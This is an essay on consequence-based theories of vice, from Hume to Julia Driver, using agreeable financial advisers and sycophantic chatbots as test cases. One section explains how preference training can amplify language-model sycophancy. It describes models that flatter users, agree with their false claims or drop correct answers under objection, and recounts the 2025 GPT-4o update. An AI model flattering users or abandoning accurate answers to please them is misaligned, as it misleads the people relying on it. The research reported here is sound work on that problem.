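# Consequence-based accounts of vice that require no bad motive

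## What vice, motive and sycophancy mean here

A vice is a bad trait of character or mind, such as cruelty, cowardice or dogmatism. Philosophers mostly agree about which traits are vices but disagree about why. Many point to the person's motives. On their view, cruelty is a vice because a cruel person wants others to suffer. Consequence-based accounts, a rival tradition that goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, hold that a trait is a vice because of its bad effects, even if the person who has it has no bad motive. Chatbots that agree with their users whether or not they are right are now an unusual test case for this tradition.

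Two financial advisers agree with whatever their clients say. If a client wants to put his pension into a cousin's restaurant, either adviser will call it a fine idea. One does it for the fees, because clients who hear "no" tend to leave. The other does it because she is fond of her clients and cannot bear to disappoint them. Over twenty years, the two advisers lose the same amount of money for the same number of people. The greedy adviser plainly has a vice, and the question is whether the kind one does too.

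In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls someone who sets out to please with no further aim obsequious, and someone who does it for money a flatterer. Both miss the same mean, a sort of friendliness, so for Aristotle the motive determines which failing a person has, but not whether they have one. This gives some support to counting the kind adviser as vicious, though it leaves open why her trait is a bad one.

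### Traits, vices and two families of answer

A character trait is a lasting psychological disposition to think, feel or act in certain ways in certain circumstances. The advisers' agreeableness is a trait because they show it with client after client and would show it with the next one, whereas telling a nervous groom that his speech was wonderful is a single act.

A moral vice is a trait, such as cruelty, that makes someone a morally worse person, usually through the way they treat others. An epistemic vice, or intellectual vice, is a vice of thinking or inquiry. Cassam, in *Vice Epistemology*, gives gullibility, dogmatism, prejudice, closed-mindedness and negligence as examples, and Crerar (2018), in *Bad Judgement*, describes an epistemic vice as an aspect of someone's character that makes them a bad knower. One trait can be a candidate for both kinds of vice. The advisers' habit, for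 example, is bad for both their clients' savings and their clients' beliefs. The advisers' own beliefs may be accurate, since either of them might know that the restaurant will fail.

Kidd (2021), in *A Case for an Historical Vice Epistemology*, recounts that Heather Battaly sorted theories of epistemic vice into effect-based and motivation-based models. Julia Driver draws much the same distinction for traits in general. She uses "evaluational internalism" for the view that motives, intentions and other things inside the agent determine how good or bad a trait is. She accepts evaluational externalism, the view that factors outside the agent, such as actual consequences, determine this.

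On a motive-based account, a vice must involve a bad motive or the lack of a good one. *Epistemic vice and motivation* (Tanesini 2018) defends a demanding version, on which someone with an intellectual vice wants to fight or keep away from something of intrinsic epistemic value, such as truth, and wants this for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Read strictly, this makes even the greedy adviser a harder case than he seemed. He keeps his clients from the truth only as a means to the fees, so he may not be opposed to truth as such. He still has a moral vice, but it would take more argument to show that he has an epistemic one.

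The looser version, on which lacking a good motive is enough for vice, may also count the kind adviser as vicious. She cares how her clients feel and perhaps cares too little whether they are right. But suppose she cares deeply about the truth and sincerely believes, from a bad book about coaching, that people judge best when nobody contradicts them. She then has no bad motive and lacks no obvious good one, but her clients still lose their pensions.

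Consequence-based accounts apply easily to this third adviser. If the trait does the same damage in all three people, it is equally bad in all three, as far as the damage goes. The trait must do harm systematically, meaning regularly and on a large scale, so one client ruined by a fluke would not count. There are other accounts besides these two families. Kidd mentions several hybrids, and Crerar argues for two distinct forms of intellectual vice, one involving motivation towards bad epistemic ends and the other an entrenched pattern of bad judgement. The adviser with the coaching book might well have the second form.

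### No bad motive, and no fault

People who defend the kind adviser are likely to say both that she meant no harm and that it isn't her fault. The first claim is about her motive, and the second is about whether anyone may hold the trait against her.

In *Blaming the intellectually vicious*, Tanesini explains that Cassam distinguishes being blameworthy for a trait from having a reprehensible one. A person is blameworthy for a trait only if she is responsible for it, which requires some control over either acquiring or revising it. People rarely control which traits they acquire, because character forms in childhood, but they can often revise them, because adults can change their habits by practice. A trait is reprehensible, in Cassam's mild sense, if it reflects badly on its owner and so leaves her open to at least some criticism, even where blame is inappropriate.

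Cassam's example is someone who was indoctrinated into dogmatism and now cannot get free of it. Blaming him seems wrong, but his dogmatism is part of the kind of thinker he is, and Cassam thinks he can still be criticized for it. Short-sightedness also gets in the way of knowledge, but it has no bearing on who a person is, and nobody thinks worse of the short-sighted.

The kind adviser is at fault, despite her kind motives, if she receives a statement every January showing what her clients have lost and ignores it. Suppose instead that her parents beat her whenever she contradicted them, and she is now unable to disagree with anyone. Blaming her seems harsh, though a client might fairly say that her character makes her a bad adviser. An adviser who nods along because he is going deaf does the same damage but has no vice. A person may also have a bad motive without being to blame for it, as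 when a man was brought up to be greedy.

A philosopher can hold that a vice requires no bad motive but that the person who has it must still be at fault. The two best-known consequence-based theories, Driver's and Cassam's, take this position. Dolin's *Against Obstructivism* explains that Driver thinks intellectual vices are bad because they produce false beliefs, that Cassam thinks they are bad because they obstruct knowledge, and that both also require the person to deserve blame or criticism. Driver does not count plain stupidity as a vice, because a stupid person may not be responsible for it. She is readier to blame stupidity that is wilful and that the person could realistically change.

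This addition is easy to overlook, but it means that showing a trait does systematic harm is only part of showing that it is a vice.

### How a language model comes to agree too much

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to act as an assistant that answers questions. Sycophancy is such a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the evidence supports. A model that agrees with a user that Canberra is the capital of Australia is not being sycophantic, because the user is right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions, which warmth alone does not meet. The user must give some cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves; the answer must shift towards that cue; and the shift must reduce accuracy, scrutiny or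 appropriate correction.

The usual explanation of sycophancy is preference training, which means training a model to give the answers that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mechanism. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference training.)

It begins with human raters, who see a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. Suppose the user has said something false, one answer agrees, and the other corrects him. A rater may favour the first answer because agreement feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake and thinks the answer is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also does the rating.

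Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score, r, chosen to reproduce the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the scores are equal, raters are as likely to choose A as not, and if A leads by one point, they choose it about 73% of the time. If raters favour agreement, it will tend to score higher.

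A bare majority for agreement does not guarantee that the reward favours agreement on average, because that depends on the average log-odds, and a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is superb, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward leans slightly towards correction on average, even though agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons.

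Last, developers train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If a model agrees with a certain false claim 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point above every correction, the share of agreeing answers rises to 64% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 2. On this analysis, preference training amplifies a tendency that the model already has, so a model that never agreed with the claim before training would still never agree with it afterward.

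Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions that each included a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, a large minority for questions with known answers. The difference in scores also predicted behaviour. When the researchers had a model produce several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others.

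Something like this seems to have happened in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to the combined effect of several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made things worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

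However, work from late 2026 makes the standard story look too simple. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. They subtracted how often the less agreeable answer was preferred from how often the more agreeable one was. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that called for correction, the gap was 23.4 points in one collection, Chatbot Arena, and slightly negative in another.

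In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. By the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, many of the sample answers were written by larger models that had been through preference training themselves, so the sycophancy might have come indirectly from preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is fairly serious.

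In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models. They found that even models with no training as assistants shift towards a claim in the prompt, and shift further when a professor makes it. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at the start but present in every version that had gone through later training. "Sycophancy" seems to cover at least two habits with different origins, which helps to explain why researchers keep getting different answers about where it comes from. Preference training can cause it, but how much of any particular model's sycophancy it explains is still uncertain.

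None of these steps requires the model to want anyone's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for signs of such a motive in four leading models. They added a user's false belief to factual questions and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The false belief shifted the answers toward error by about the same amount in both cases. The same false claim shifted them more when it came from a credible outside source than when it came from the user. On this evidence, models answering factual multiple-choice questions resemble a credulous adviser more than a greedy or a kind one, though flattery about a user's poems may work differently.

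### Three questions for any account

If a sycophantic model has no real motive, it is hard to attribute a vice to it on a motive-based account. A consequence-based account can at least start from the effects of the model's sycophancy, but how well it applies depends on the answers to three questions.

Most definitions of vice mention persons or character, but a language model is not obviously a person and may not have a character. Cassam argues that attitudes and ways of thinking can be vices, as well as character traits, but these still belong to human beings.

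A consequence-based account of vice depends on which effects count. Lost savings, false beliefs and lost knowledge are different harms, and a trait might cause one without the others. For example, an adviser who always agrees with clients who happen to be right leaves them with true beliefs but poor reasons for holding them. It also matters whether good effects can cancel bad ones, since people enjoy agreement and sometimes need encouragement.

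If bad effects are enough to make a trait a vice, the case against a sycophantic model depends only on how much harm the sycophancy does. If whoever has the trait must also deserve blame or criticism, someone has to explain how a model could deserve either when its developers chose the training that shaped it.

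## Traits judged by their effects, from Hume to 1976

On the simplest consequence-based account, a trait is a vice exactly when its consequences are bad, in whatever way turns out to matter. In *Consequentialism and Virtue*, Hartman and Bronson start from this account and its counterpart for virtue, and they say that David Hume, Jeremy Bentham, Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore came close to it "to varying degrees". None of the four quite held it, and their reservations usually concerned motive or intention.

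### Hume on monks and fathers

In the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume maintains that personal merit consists entirely of mental qualities that are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. He finds that what he calls the "monkish virtues", which include celibacy, fasting, penance, self-denial, humility, silence and solitude, meet none of these four criteria. He says they do not make a man richer, more valuable to society, better company or better able to enjoy himself.

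Failing the tests would only show that these traits are not virtues. To call them vices, Hume needs the further claim that they stupefy the understanding, harden the heart and sour the temper, and so work against everything that real virtues promote. He never accuses the monk of a bad motive, and his argument holds even if the monk fasts out of a sincere love of God. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, a recent paper that defends Hume's reasoning here, argues that a disposition that benefits nobody can hardly be a virtue, however good the motive. Hume also thinks that if strong liquor did no more damage to mind and body than air or water, drinking any amount of it would be no more vicious than breathing.

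Davie (1999) argues in *Hume on Monkish Virtues* that Hume's formula, followed without prejudice, does not justify rejecting the monkish traits. One might argue, for example, that a monk who loves solitude has a trait that is agreeable to himself, and that humble people are often good company. Hume's claim that fasting hardens the heart is empirical, but he supports it with little more than the agreement of "men of sense". Anyone who judges traits by their effects needs evidence about those effects, and Hume and some later writers were casual about providing it.

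Eleven years earlier, Hume had seemed to say something quite different. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he writes that virtuous actions get their merit only from virtuous motives. People blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. They take back the blame if they find out that he had the right motive but was stopped from acting on it by some circumstance they did not know about.

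The two passages are compatible because one is about what makes an action good and the other is about what makes a quality of mind good. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume explains that actions matter only as signs of lasting qualities of mind, and that we approve of these qualities mostly because they tend to benefit people. On this reading, the father's neglect is bad because it is a sign that he lacks affection, and that lack is bad largely because of what tends to happen to the children of such fathers. Hume allows that some qualities, such as wit, please people immediately, whatever their effects, but he thinks that reflecting on a quality's tendency has by far the greater influence on our judgments.

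He even counts some traits that involve no particular motive as defects, including a blundering understanding, irresolution and bad judgement in business. He remarks that many men would sooner admit to the greatest crimes than be suspected of these.

Hume's account of vice is close to a consequence-based one, but it differs in three ways. First, effects matter to Hume because of how people feel when they contemplate them. A vice is a quality that displeases a spectator who sets aside his own interests and sympathises with whoever has to live with it. Second, Hume also looks at what a trait is fitted to do, which may differ from what it does. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", he writes, and a benevolent man in a dungeon remains benevolent although he can help nobody, much as a well-planned house is pleasing even if no one will ever live in it. Third, Hume requires a virtuous motive for a virtuous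 action, which is why *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* describes Driver as more radical than Hume, although she meant to go no further than he did.

The three agreeable financial advisers are an awkward case for Hume. Their habit is agreeable to others at the time but ruinous to them later, and he gives no rule for weighing the pleasure against the harm. His emphasis on a trait's tendency suggests that he would call the habit a vice in all three, including the well-meaning one with the coaching book.

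### Bentham on motives and dispositions

Bentham argues in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that no kind of motive is bad in itself. He says a motive is just pleasure or pain operating in a certain way. A person acts to gain some pleasure or avoid some pain, and since pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, neither aim can be bad in itself. In a footnote, Bentham accepts that even the pleasure a cruel man takes in his enemy's suffering is good, taken by itself, until its bad effects arrive.

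Bentham supports the argument with many examples. Out of curiosity, a boy may read an improving book, spin a top or let a mad ox loose in a crowd. The motive is the same each time, but people call it abominable only in the case of the ox. Bentham thinks people overlook the shared motive because many names for motives already imply approval or disapproval. People call sexual desire "lust" when they think its effects are bad, so "lust is a bad motive" is true only as a remark about the word. Another of his examples closely resembles the case of the advisers. The desire to win favor may lead a man to make a woman happy or to poison her enemy, and people call the same desire servility when he indulges someone richer than himself.

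In the next chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham says that although a person's motives are neither good nor bad in themselves, his disposition can be. A disposition, like everything else, is good or bad according to its effects on the happiness of the community. But Bentham defines a bad disposition more narrowly. A man has a "mischievous" disposition when, "by the influence of no matter what motives", he is presumably more apt to do, or to intend, acts that appear to him harmful than acts that appear to him beneficial. If he expects an act to do harm, his disposition looks just as bad even if the act happens to do good. Bentham says that we can't infer whether a man's disposition is good or bad from the outcome alone.

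So Bentham doesn't require a bad motive, but he still requires foresight. He thinks this requirement makes little difference, because people mostly bring about what they intend. A butcher who means to knock down an ox usually does, though he may occasionally hit a man instead, and a grocer who means to sell sugar seldom sells arsenic by mistake. Someone who intends harm once is also likely to intend it again. A person's intentions are therefore good evidence of the effects he will go on having. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, replies that this is roughly true of the short-term consequences of actions but wildly optimistic about the long-term ones.

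Motives matter to Bentham too, as evidence of what a person will do next. In one of his examples, a man whose large family is about to starve steals a loaf, shares it among the children and keeps none for himself. Bentham says it would be hard to infer from this that the man's disposition is mischievous on the whole. In another, a man whose only child is hungry but in no danger sets fire to a house full of people to steal money for bread. Both men act out of goodwill, but the second can hardly fail to see the harm he is doing.

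The three advisers do the same damage, but their dispositions differ under Bentham's definition. The greedy one has a mischievous disposition because he knows what his clients are losing. Whether the kind one has a mischievous disposition depends on how clearly she sees the losses. The one who believes her coaching book expects her agreement to help, so there is nothing wrong with her disposition.

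Bentham does not always keep to this definition. François Ravaillac, who assassinated Henry IV of France in 1610, acted from religious zeal and may well have thought he was doing good. If so, the definition gives no reason to call his disposition mischievous. Yet Bentham says that only people like Ravaillac would call such a disposition a good one. A few paragraphs earlier, he had said he would assume throughout that an act's real tendency matches its apparent one, but this assumption is least likely to hold for fanatics.

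In *Against Consequentialist Theories of Virtue and Vice*, Calder (2007) criticises both Bentham and Driver for defining vice by its consequences. That description fits Bentham's general principle better than his definition of vice. Bentham was also reluctant to call dispositions "vicious", because he feared that the word would put private weaknesses on a level with crimes.

### Sidgwick and Moore

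Sidgwick was also a utilitarian, but in *Methods of Ethics* he carefully reported what ordinary people think about virtue, and he found that they care about feeling. He says it is hard to treat loyalty or patriotism as a virtue without any emotion in it, and that steady, practical affection seems a higher excellence than a mere will to do good. Part of his reason, though, is that affection leads to better acts. In a passage that Adams quotes, Sidgwick adds that a utilitarian need not think universal benevolence is always the best motive. If experience shows that people produce more happiness by often acting from other motives, those motives are preferable on utilitarian grounds.

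In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore defines a virtue, without reference to feeling, as a habitual disposition to perform actions that generally produce the best possible results. He argues that people would at once stop calling a trait a virtue if someone showed that it was generally harmful, but not if someone showed only that it had no value in itself. He concludes that a virtue must by definition be good as a means, but need not be good in itself.

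Moore defines virtues as dispositions to do one's duty, and duties as useful actions that people are often tempted to neglect, so a useful habit such as a healthy appetite is not a virtue. Because the usefulness of a habit depends on circumstances, a virtue in one state of society may not be a virtue in another.

Moore uses himself as an example of virtue without a good motive. He habitually refrains from stealing, without ever thinking that this is his duty or that any good will come of it. He says that if we therefore denied he was honest, we would go grossly against common usage. His honesty is a virtue even though it has no intrinsic value, just as his habits in getting dressed have none. He suspects that most virtues are like this, and that this is just as well because habit saves effort.

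That seems right about not stealing but less convincing about gratitude. A man who sends thank-you letters automatically may do all the good that grateful people do, but many would still say he isn't grateful, and Sidgwick would have had some sympathy with them.

Moore comes closest of the four to a pure consequence-based account, but he defines virtue rather than vice. Negating his definition does not by itself define vice, because a habit that is not a virtue may simply be useless. The natural counterpart would define a vice as a habitual disposition to perform actions that generally do harm. This would apply to the adviser with the coaching book, but Moore does not propose it in his discussion of virtue.

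### Adams on the best motive and the right act

Robert Adams thought that philosophers had written a great deal about actions and a fair amount about traits, but much less about motives. He uses "motive" to mean a desire, considered as something that gives rise to action. A strong and lasting desire for something general, such as money, may amount to a character trait, but many motives are too brief to count as traits.

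Adams begins with an inconsistency in Bentham. If things other than pleasure and pain are good or bad only through their effects, then Bentham should judge a motive by all its effects, but he looks mainly at the intentions it produces. Adams constructs motive utilitarianism to correct this. The theory holds that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility, meaning that it contributes more to human happiness. His main example shows why this theory differs from act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness.

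Jack, an art lover, is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. He planned to spend the morning there but is staying all day, so he will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. He is now looking at the carvings on the choir screen, which he enjoys less than the rest and will not remember well. He knows, without paying it much attention, that he would be happier on balance if he skipped them, but he wants to see everything more than he wants to maximise utility. By act-utilitarian standards, he is acting wrongly.

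If Jack had cared more about maximising utility, however, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral less. Suppose he gets 100 units of happiness from his absorbed visit and loses 10 by lingering, which leaves 90. A more calculating Jack never lingers, but watching the clock reduces his happiness to 70. The absorbed Jack's motive is better by 20 units, even though it makes him do several things that are wrong.

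Adams doubts that Jack could have enjoyed himself just as much and left on time, because a great concern to maximize utility tends to spoil people's enjoyment. Still, the enjoyment does not make it right to linger, because Jack's pleasure in the rest of the cathedral comes from the same absorption that keeps him at the choir screen, not from his standing there.

An act utilitarian might also suppose that Jack once trained himself to be carefree, for good utilitarian reasons, and that his lingering is an inescapable part of that larger right act. In the same way, a man who is right to jump from a burning building is not wrong to hit the ground. Adams answers that the man has no further choice once he has jumped, whereas Jack can leave the choir screen whenever he wants.

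Two more of Adams's characters, Martha and Mary, bear more directly on vice. Martha's desire to maximise utility dominates her, and she does the right thing as often as she can. She realises that she and her friends would be happier if she had some real enthusiasms, but she has tried many times to acquire them and failed. Mary has always had them, and largely for that reason her motives have done more good than Martha's. A motive utilitarian will take this as a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to say that Martha has lived less well than Mary. That is a criticism of what Martha is like, though it is hard to see what anyone could blame her for. Cassam would criticise the man who cannot escape the dogmatism of his upbringing in much the same way.

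Adams did not believe that any purely utilitarian theory of motives was correct. An industrialist's greed may sometimes do more good than a kinder motive would, yet people still want to call greed the worse motive. Judging a motive by its average effects across everyone who might have it would explain this, but the average depends on how one describes the motive. A woman's wish to protect Henry Franklin may also be a wish to protect her husband, to protect the head of her government, and to protect a man who has betrayed the public's trust, and these kinds of wishes have very different effects on average. The same difficulty arises for traits. "Agreeing with clients" might be harmless on average even if "agreeing with clients about their pensions" is disastrous.

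Adams mentions that one could also make a "character-utilitarian" judgement about traits, but he does not develop the idea. By 1976, none of these writers had defined vice so that a lasting trait counts as one because of the harm it does, whatever its owner wants, intends or expects. Such a definition would have to specify how much harm is enough, over what period and among which people. It would also have to deal with the adviser and her coaching book, since her disposition is not bad by Bentham's definition.

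## Julia Driver's theory of virtue and vice, 1989–2001

Julia Driver, then a philosopher at Dartmouth College, defined virtues and vices solely by their effects. She wanted to show that consequentialism, the view that moral qualities depend entirely on consequences, could account for virtue at least as well as the followers of Aristotle and Kant could. Driver (2001) begins *Uneasy Virtue* with the question of how much a good person has to know, rather than with consequences.

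### Virtues that involve ignorance

For Aristotle, a generous person must see that someone is in need, help knowingly, and have practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what to do. Driver thinks that most later writers on virtue have kept some version of this requirement. She quotes J. L. Mackie, for whom a virtue goes together with "seeing things as they are", while a vice distorts a person's view of the situation and cannot persist without the distortion.

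Driver's counterexamples are traits that people admire even though they involve a mistake. In *The Virtues of Ignorance*, a chapter of the book, she describes virtues that either do not require a person to know that she is doing right or require her to be ignorant. She includes modesty, blind charity, impulsive courage, and some kinds of forgiveness and trust. A blindly charitable person sees the good in others and misses their defects. According to the notes in *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007), Driver thinks that an impulsively courageous person fails to infer that she is in danger, and that a trusting person overlooks evidence that what she hears is false.

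Modesty is Driver's main case, and she had defended her account of it since 1989. On this account, a modest person underestimates her own worth to a limited degree, despite the evidence. Einstein would have been modest if he had thought himself a great physicist but not the greatest of the twentieth century. Driver adds the condition about evidence to exclude someone who is unaware of his talents only because nobody has mentioned them, and who would become conceited as soon as somebody did. The modest person is insensitive to her own merit, but she doesn't knowingly defy the evidence.

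The account explains why "I am modest" is an odd thing to say. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) points out, modesty is itself a good quality, so a modest person will tend to underrate it too.

Driver quotes Sherlock Holmes, who says that modesty is not a virtue because modest people underestimate themselves and a logician should see everything exactly as it is. Driver agrees that modest people underestimate themselves, but she still considers modesty a virtue. She finds ignorance of one's own merits charming, much as people say that a woman is more beautiful for not knowing that she is. She also thinks modesty does good, because someone who isn't busy ranking herself against others provokes less envy.

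Huckleberry Finn makes a different kind of mistake. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck understands well enough what will happen to Jim, but he believes that he ought to turn him in. He feels crushing guilt about running off with what he takes to be Miss Watson's property, but he is too sympathetic to give Jim up. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett had used the case to distinguish sympathy, just a feeling for someone in trouble, from a judgment about what one ought to do. Driver thinks that Huck's sympathy is a virtue even though his moral judgment is wrong.

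If Driver is right about these cases, a person can have a virtue without accurate knowledge, as modest people do, and without a correct moral judgment, as Huck does. Her argument against Aristotle requires only that a modest person can be ignorant and still be virtuous, not that modesty always involves ignorance. She also likes that ordinary, muddled people can then have virtues, and regards the classical account as intellectually elitist. Hartman and Bronson doubt that this is an advantage, since nobody would prefer one account of excellent health to another for counting more people as healthy.

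A more serious difficulty concerns what the modest person is ignorant of. Driver defends ignorance by saying that she doesn't know the names and addresses of most people who walk past her office window, and that this isn't bad. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) responds with two cases. If a modest woman doesn't know something worth knowing, such as how good a parent she would be to an orphan she is thinking of adopting, her ignorance looks like a flaw, and it is unclear why anyone should call it a virtue. If she instead underestimates how long she can put up with a mild itch, there is nothing wrong with that, but it isn't an intellectual failing either, so Aristotle could accept it.

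Driver might answer that ignorance of something important can be bad in itself and still do enough good to be a virtue. The paper replies that she cannot yet appeal to good effects, because she uses the claim that modesty is a virtue as evidence that effects are what matter. This is a fair objection to the order of her argument, but it does less damage to her definition, which could be correct for other reasons, such as Hume's.

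A person can be wrong about many things and still mean well, so the virtues of ignorance do not show that virtue can do without good motives. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* raises this objection and credits it to Michael Slote. Blind charity seems virtuous only if it comes from something like a tendency to see the best in people, and Huck seems virtuous only if he wants to help a friend rather than spite his aunt. Driver accepts that some virtues involve particular motives. Generosity, for example, typically involves a desire to benefit others. But she denies that this holds for virtue in general, and her denial relies more on her definition of virtue than on the examples of modesty and Huck.

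### Traits that nobody chose

Driver also rejects the idea that people must choose their virtues and vices. Phineas Gage was by all accounts intelligent, responsible and very likable until an accident injured his frontal lobes. Afterward he was untrustworthy, and as far as researchers know, he could not have prevented the change. If vices had to be voluntary, Gage would have had none. Driver thinks it much more plausible that he was "genuinely vicious", though we might not blame him for becoming so. She also imagines a counterpart who was nasty and insensitive before a blow to the head and is sweet and gentle after it. His new traits are virtues, although he did nothing to acquire them.

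People seem to admire a generous man more if he had to work at being generous. Driver's explanation is that he has two good traits, generosity and a disposition to improve himself, and that the extra admiration is for the second. In the conclusion of her book, she says that a trait that produces good is a moral virtue "however acquired".

Driver's theory of moral vice therefore does not require the person to be at fault. The kind financial adviser whose parents beat her whenever she contradicted them is unable to disagree with anyone. If that inability is a trait of a harmful type, she has a moral vice on this theory, even though it would be cruel to blame her.

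### The definition and its terms

Driver defines a virtue as any "character trait that produces more good (in the actual world) than not systematically". Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, correspondingly defines a moral vice as a character trait that systematically produces more bad than not in the actual world. Neither definition refers to what the person wants, believes or expects. A trait is neither a virtue nor a vice if it has no effects, or if its good and bad effects exactly balance. Few traits are so neutral, and Hartman and Bronson object that almost every character trait seems to count as a virtue or a vice.

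Driver distinguishes moral virtues, which mainly benefit other people, from prudential ones, which mainly benefit the person who has them, but she regards the distinction as largely a matter of terminology.

Driver decides whether one person's trait is a virtue by looking at everyone who has a trait of the same type. Suppose a hundred financial advisers habitually agree with their clients, and one of them works in a town where restaurants never fail. His clients benefit greatly from his habit. But if the habit does more harm than good across all hundred advisers, he has a vice like the rest of them.

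Much therefore depends on how one describes the trait, as it did for Adams, who worried about how to describe a wife's wish to protect her husband. Hartman and Bronson point out that if one describes traits finely enough, each person's trait may be the only one of its type. Then only its own effects would count, and the lucky adviser would not have a vice.

According to Hartman and Bronson, Onora O'Neill objected to the word "produces" in 2004, arguing that traits typically do not cause behaviour. Driver responded by requiring only that a trait "make a difference" to what happens. This requirement is weaker, because causing something is one way of making a difference to it. It also suits traits that show in what people don't do. For example, it sounds strained to say that a cashier's honesty produces a full till, but the till would probably be emptier without it.

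Driver uses "good" to mean social flourishing, the flourishing of beings in the moral community. This has subjective and objective parts, but she gives no full account of it. Hartman and Bronson think she must also count preventing bad things as good, since one of her examples of a virtue depends on it. The vagueness matters when assessing a trait like agreeableness. The advisers' clients enjoy hearing that their plans are wonderful, and this would count heavily in the trait's favor if flourishing depended largely on enjoyment. The trait would look worse if flourishing depended more on what people know and achieve.

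Long-term effects count as well. In *Virtue and the Will*, the last main chapter of the book, Driver asks readers to suppose that generosity helps the needy at first but eventually undermines their characters, with devastating results. If generosity did this systematically, it would not be a moral virtue. Driver thinks people are quite likely wrong about some traits they now call virtues, because they have missed the harm these traits do. On her account, a trait's actual effects determine whether it is a virtue, although people can judge it only by the effects they foresee.

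Driver differs most from Bentham on this point. The adviser who believes her coaching book has nothing wrong with her disposition by Bentham's definition, but she may well have a vice by Driver's, because her clients lose their pensions regardless of what she expected.

### Luck and circumstances

The words "in the actual world" exclude what a trait would have done if things had gone differently. Driver excludes these effects because she thinks moral evaluation has a practical purpose and what happens in other possible worlds has very little practical importance. She also wants to keep virtue connected to the world. If expected effects were enough, a trait might be a virtue even if it never did anyone any good.

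A drawback of Driver's theory is that luck can affect whether someone is virtuous. In the book's *Introduction*, she acknowledges that critics of utilitarianism think it makes people hostage to moral luck. She partly accepts this and calls luck a "fact of life". Later critics, including Hartman, have argued that the effects a trait would have in similar circumstances should count too.

Driver also allows the same trait to be a virtue in one context and not in another within the actual world. Aggression, for example, may have been a virtue in ancient times but no longer is. Her best-known example is chastity in women. She thinks it was once a virtue because women who were not chaste faced disastrous consequences, and that it stopped being one when birth control and paternity tests made many of those consequences avoidable.

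In Driver's example, some of the disasters that chastity prevented were presumably harms that other people inflicted on unchaste women. If so, a community can turn a trait into a virtue by punishing everyone who lacks it, which seems strange. Driver could reply that the punishments came from vices and that chastity still protected women from being punished. But it would be odd to conclude that the women who defied the rules had worse characters for it.

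Driver says the relevant context depends on which factors make it useful to focus on one context rather than another. Hartman and Bronson take her to mean that we should separate contexts when a difference in surroundings explains why the same trait does good in one place and harm in another. This is sensible, but it gives people some freedom to choose the answer they want. For example, the lucky adviser can argue that his town is a separate context, while his critics can reply that he is one of a hundred advisers and the other ninety-nine do harm.

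### How much harm makes a vice

The phrase "more good than not systematically" is hard to interpret when a trait usually does good but does more harm in total. Suppose people exercise a trait 1,000 times. On 700 occasions it does 2 units of good each time, and on the other 300 it does 6 units of harm. The good comes to 700 × 2 = 1,400 units and the harm to 300 × 6 = 1,800, a net loss of 400 units, or 0.4 units per exercise. Agreeing with clients might be like this if most of their plans are sensible and benefit from a little encouragement, but a bad plan can use up a client's pension.

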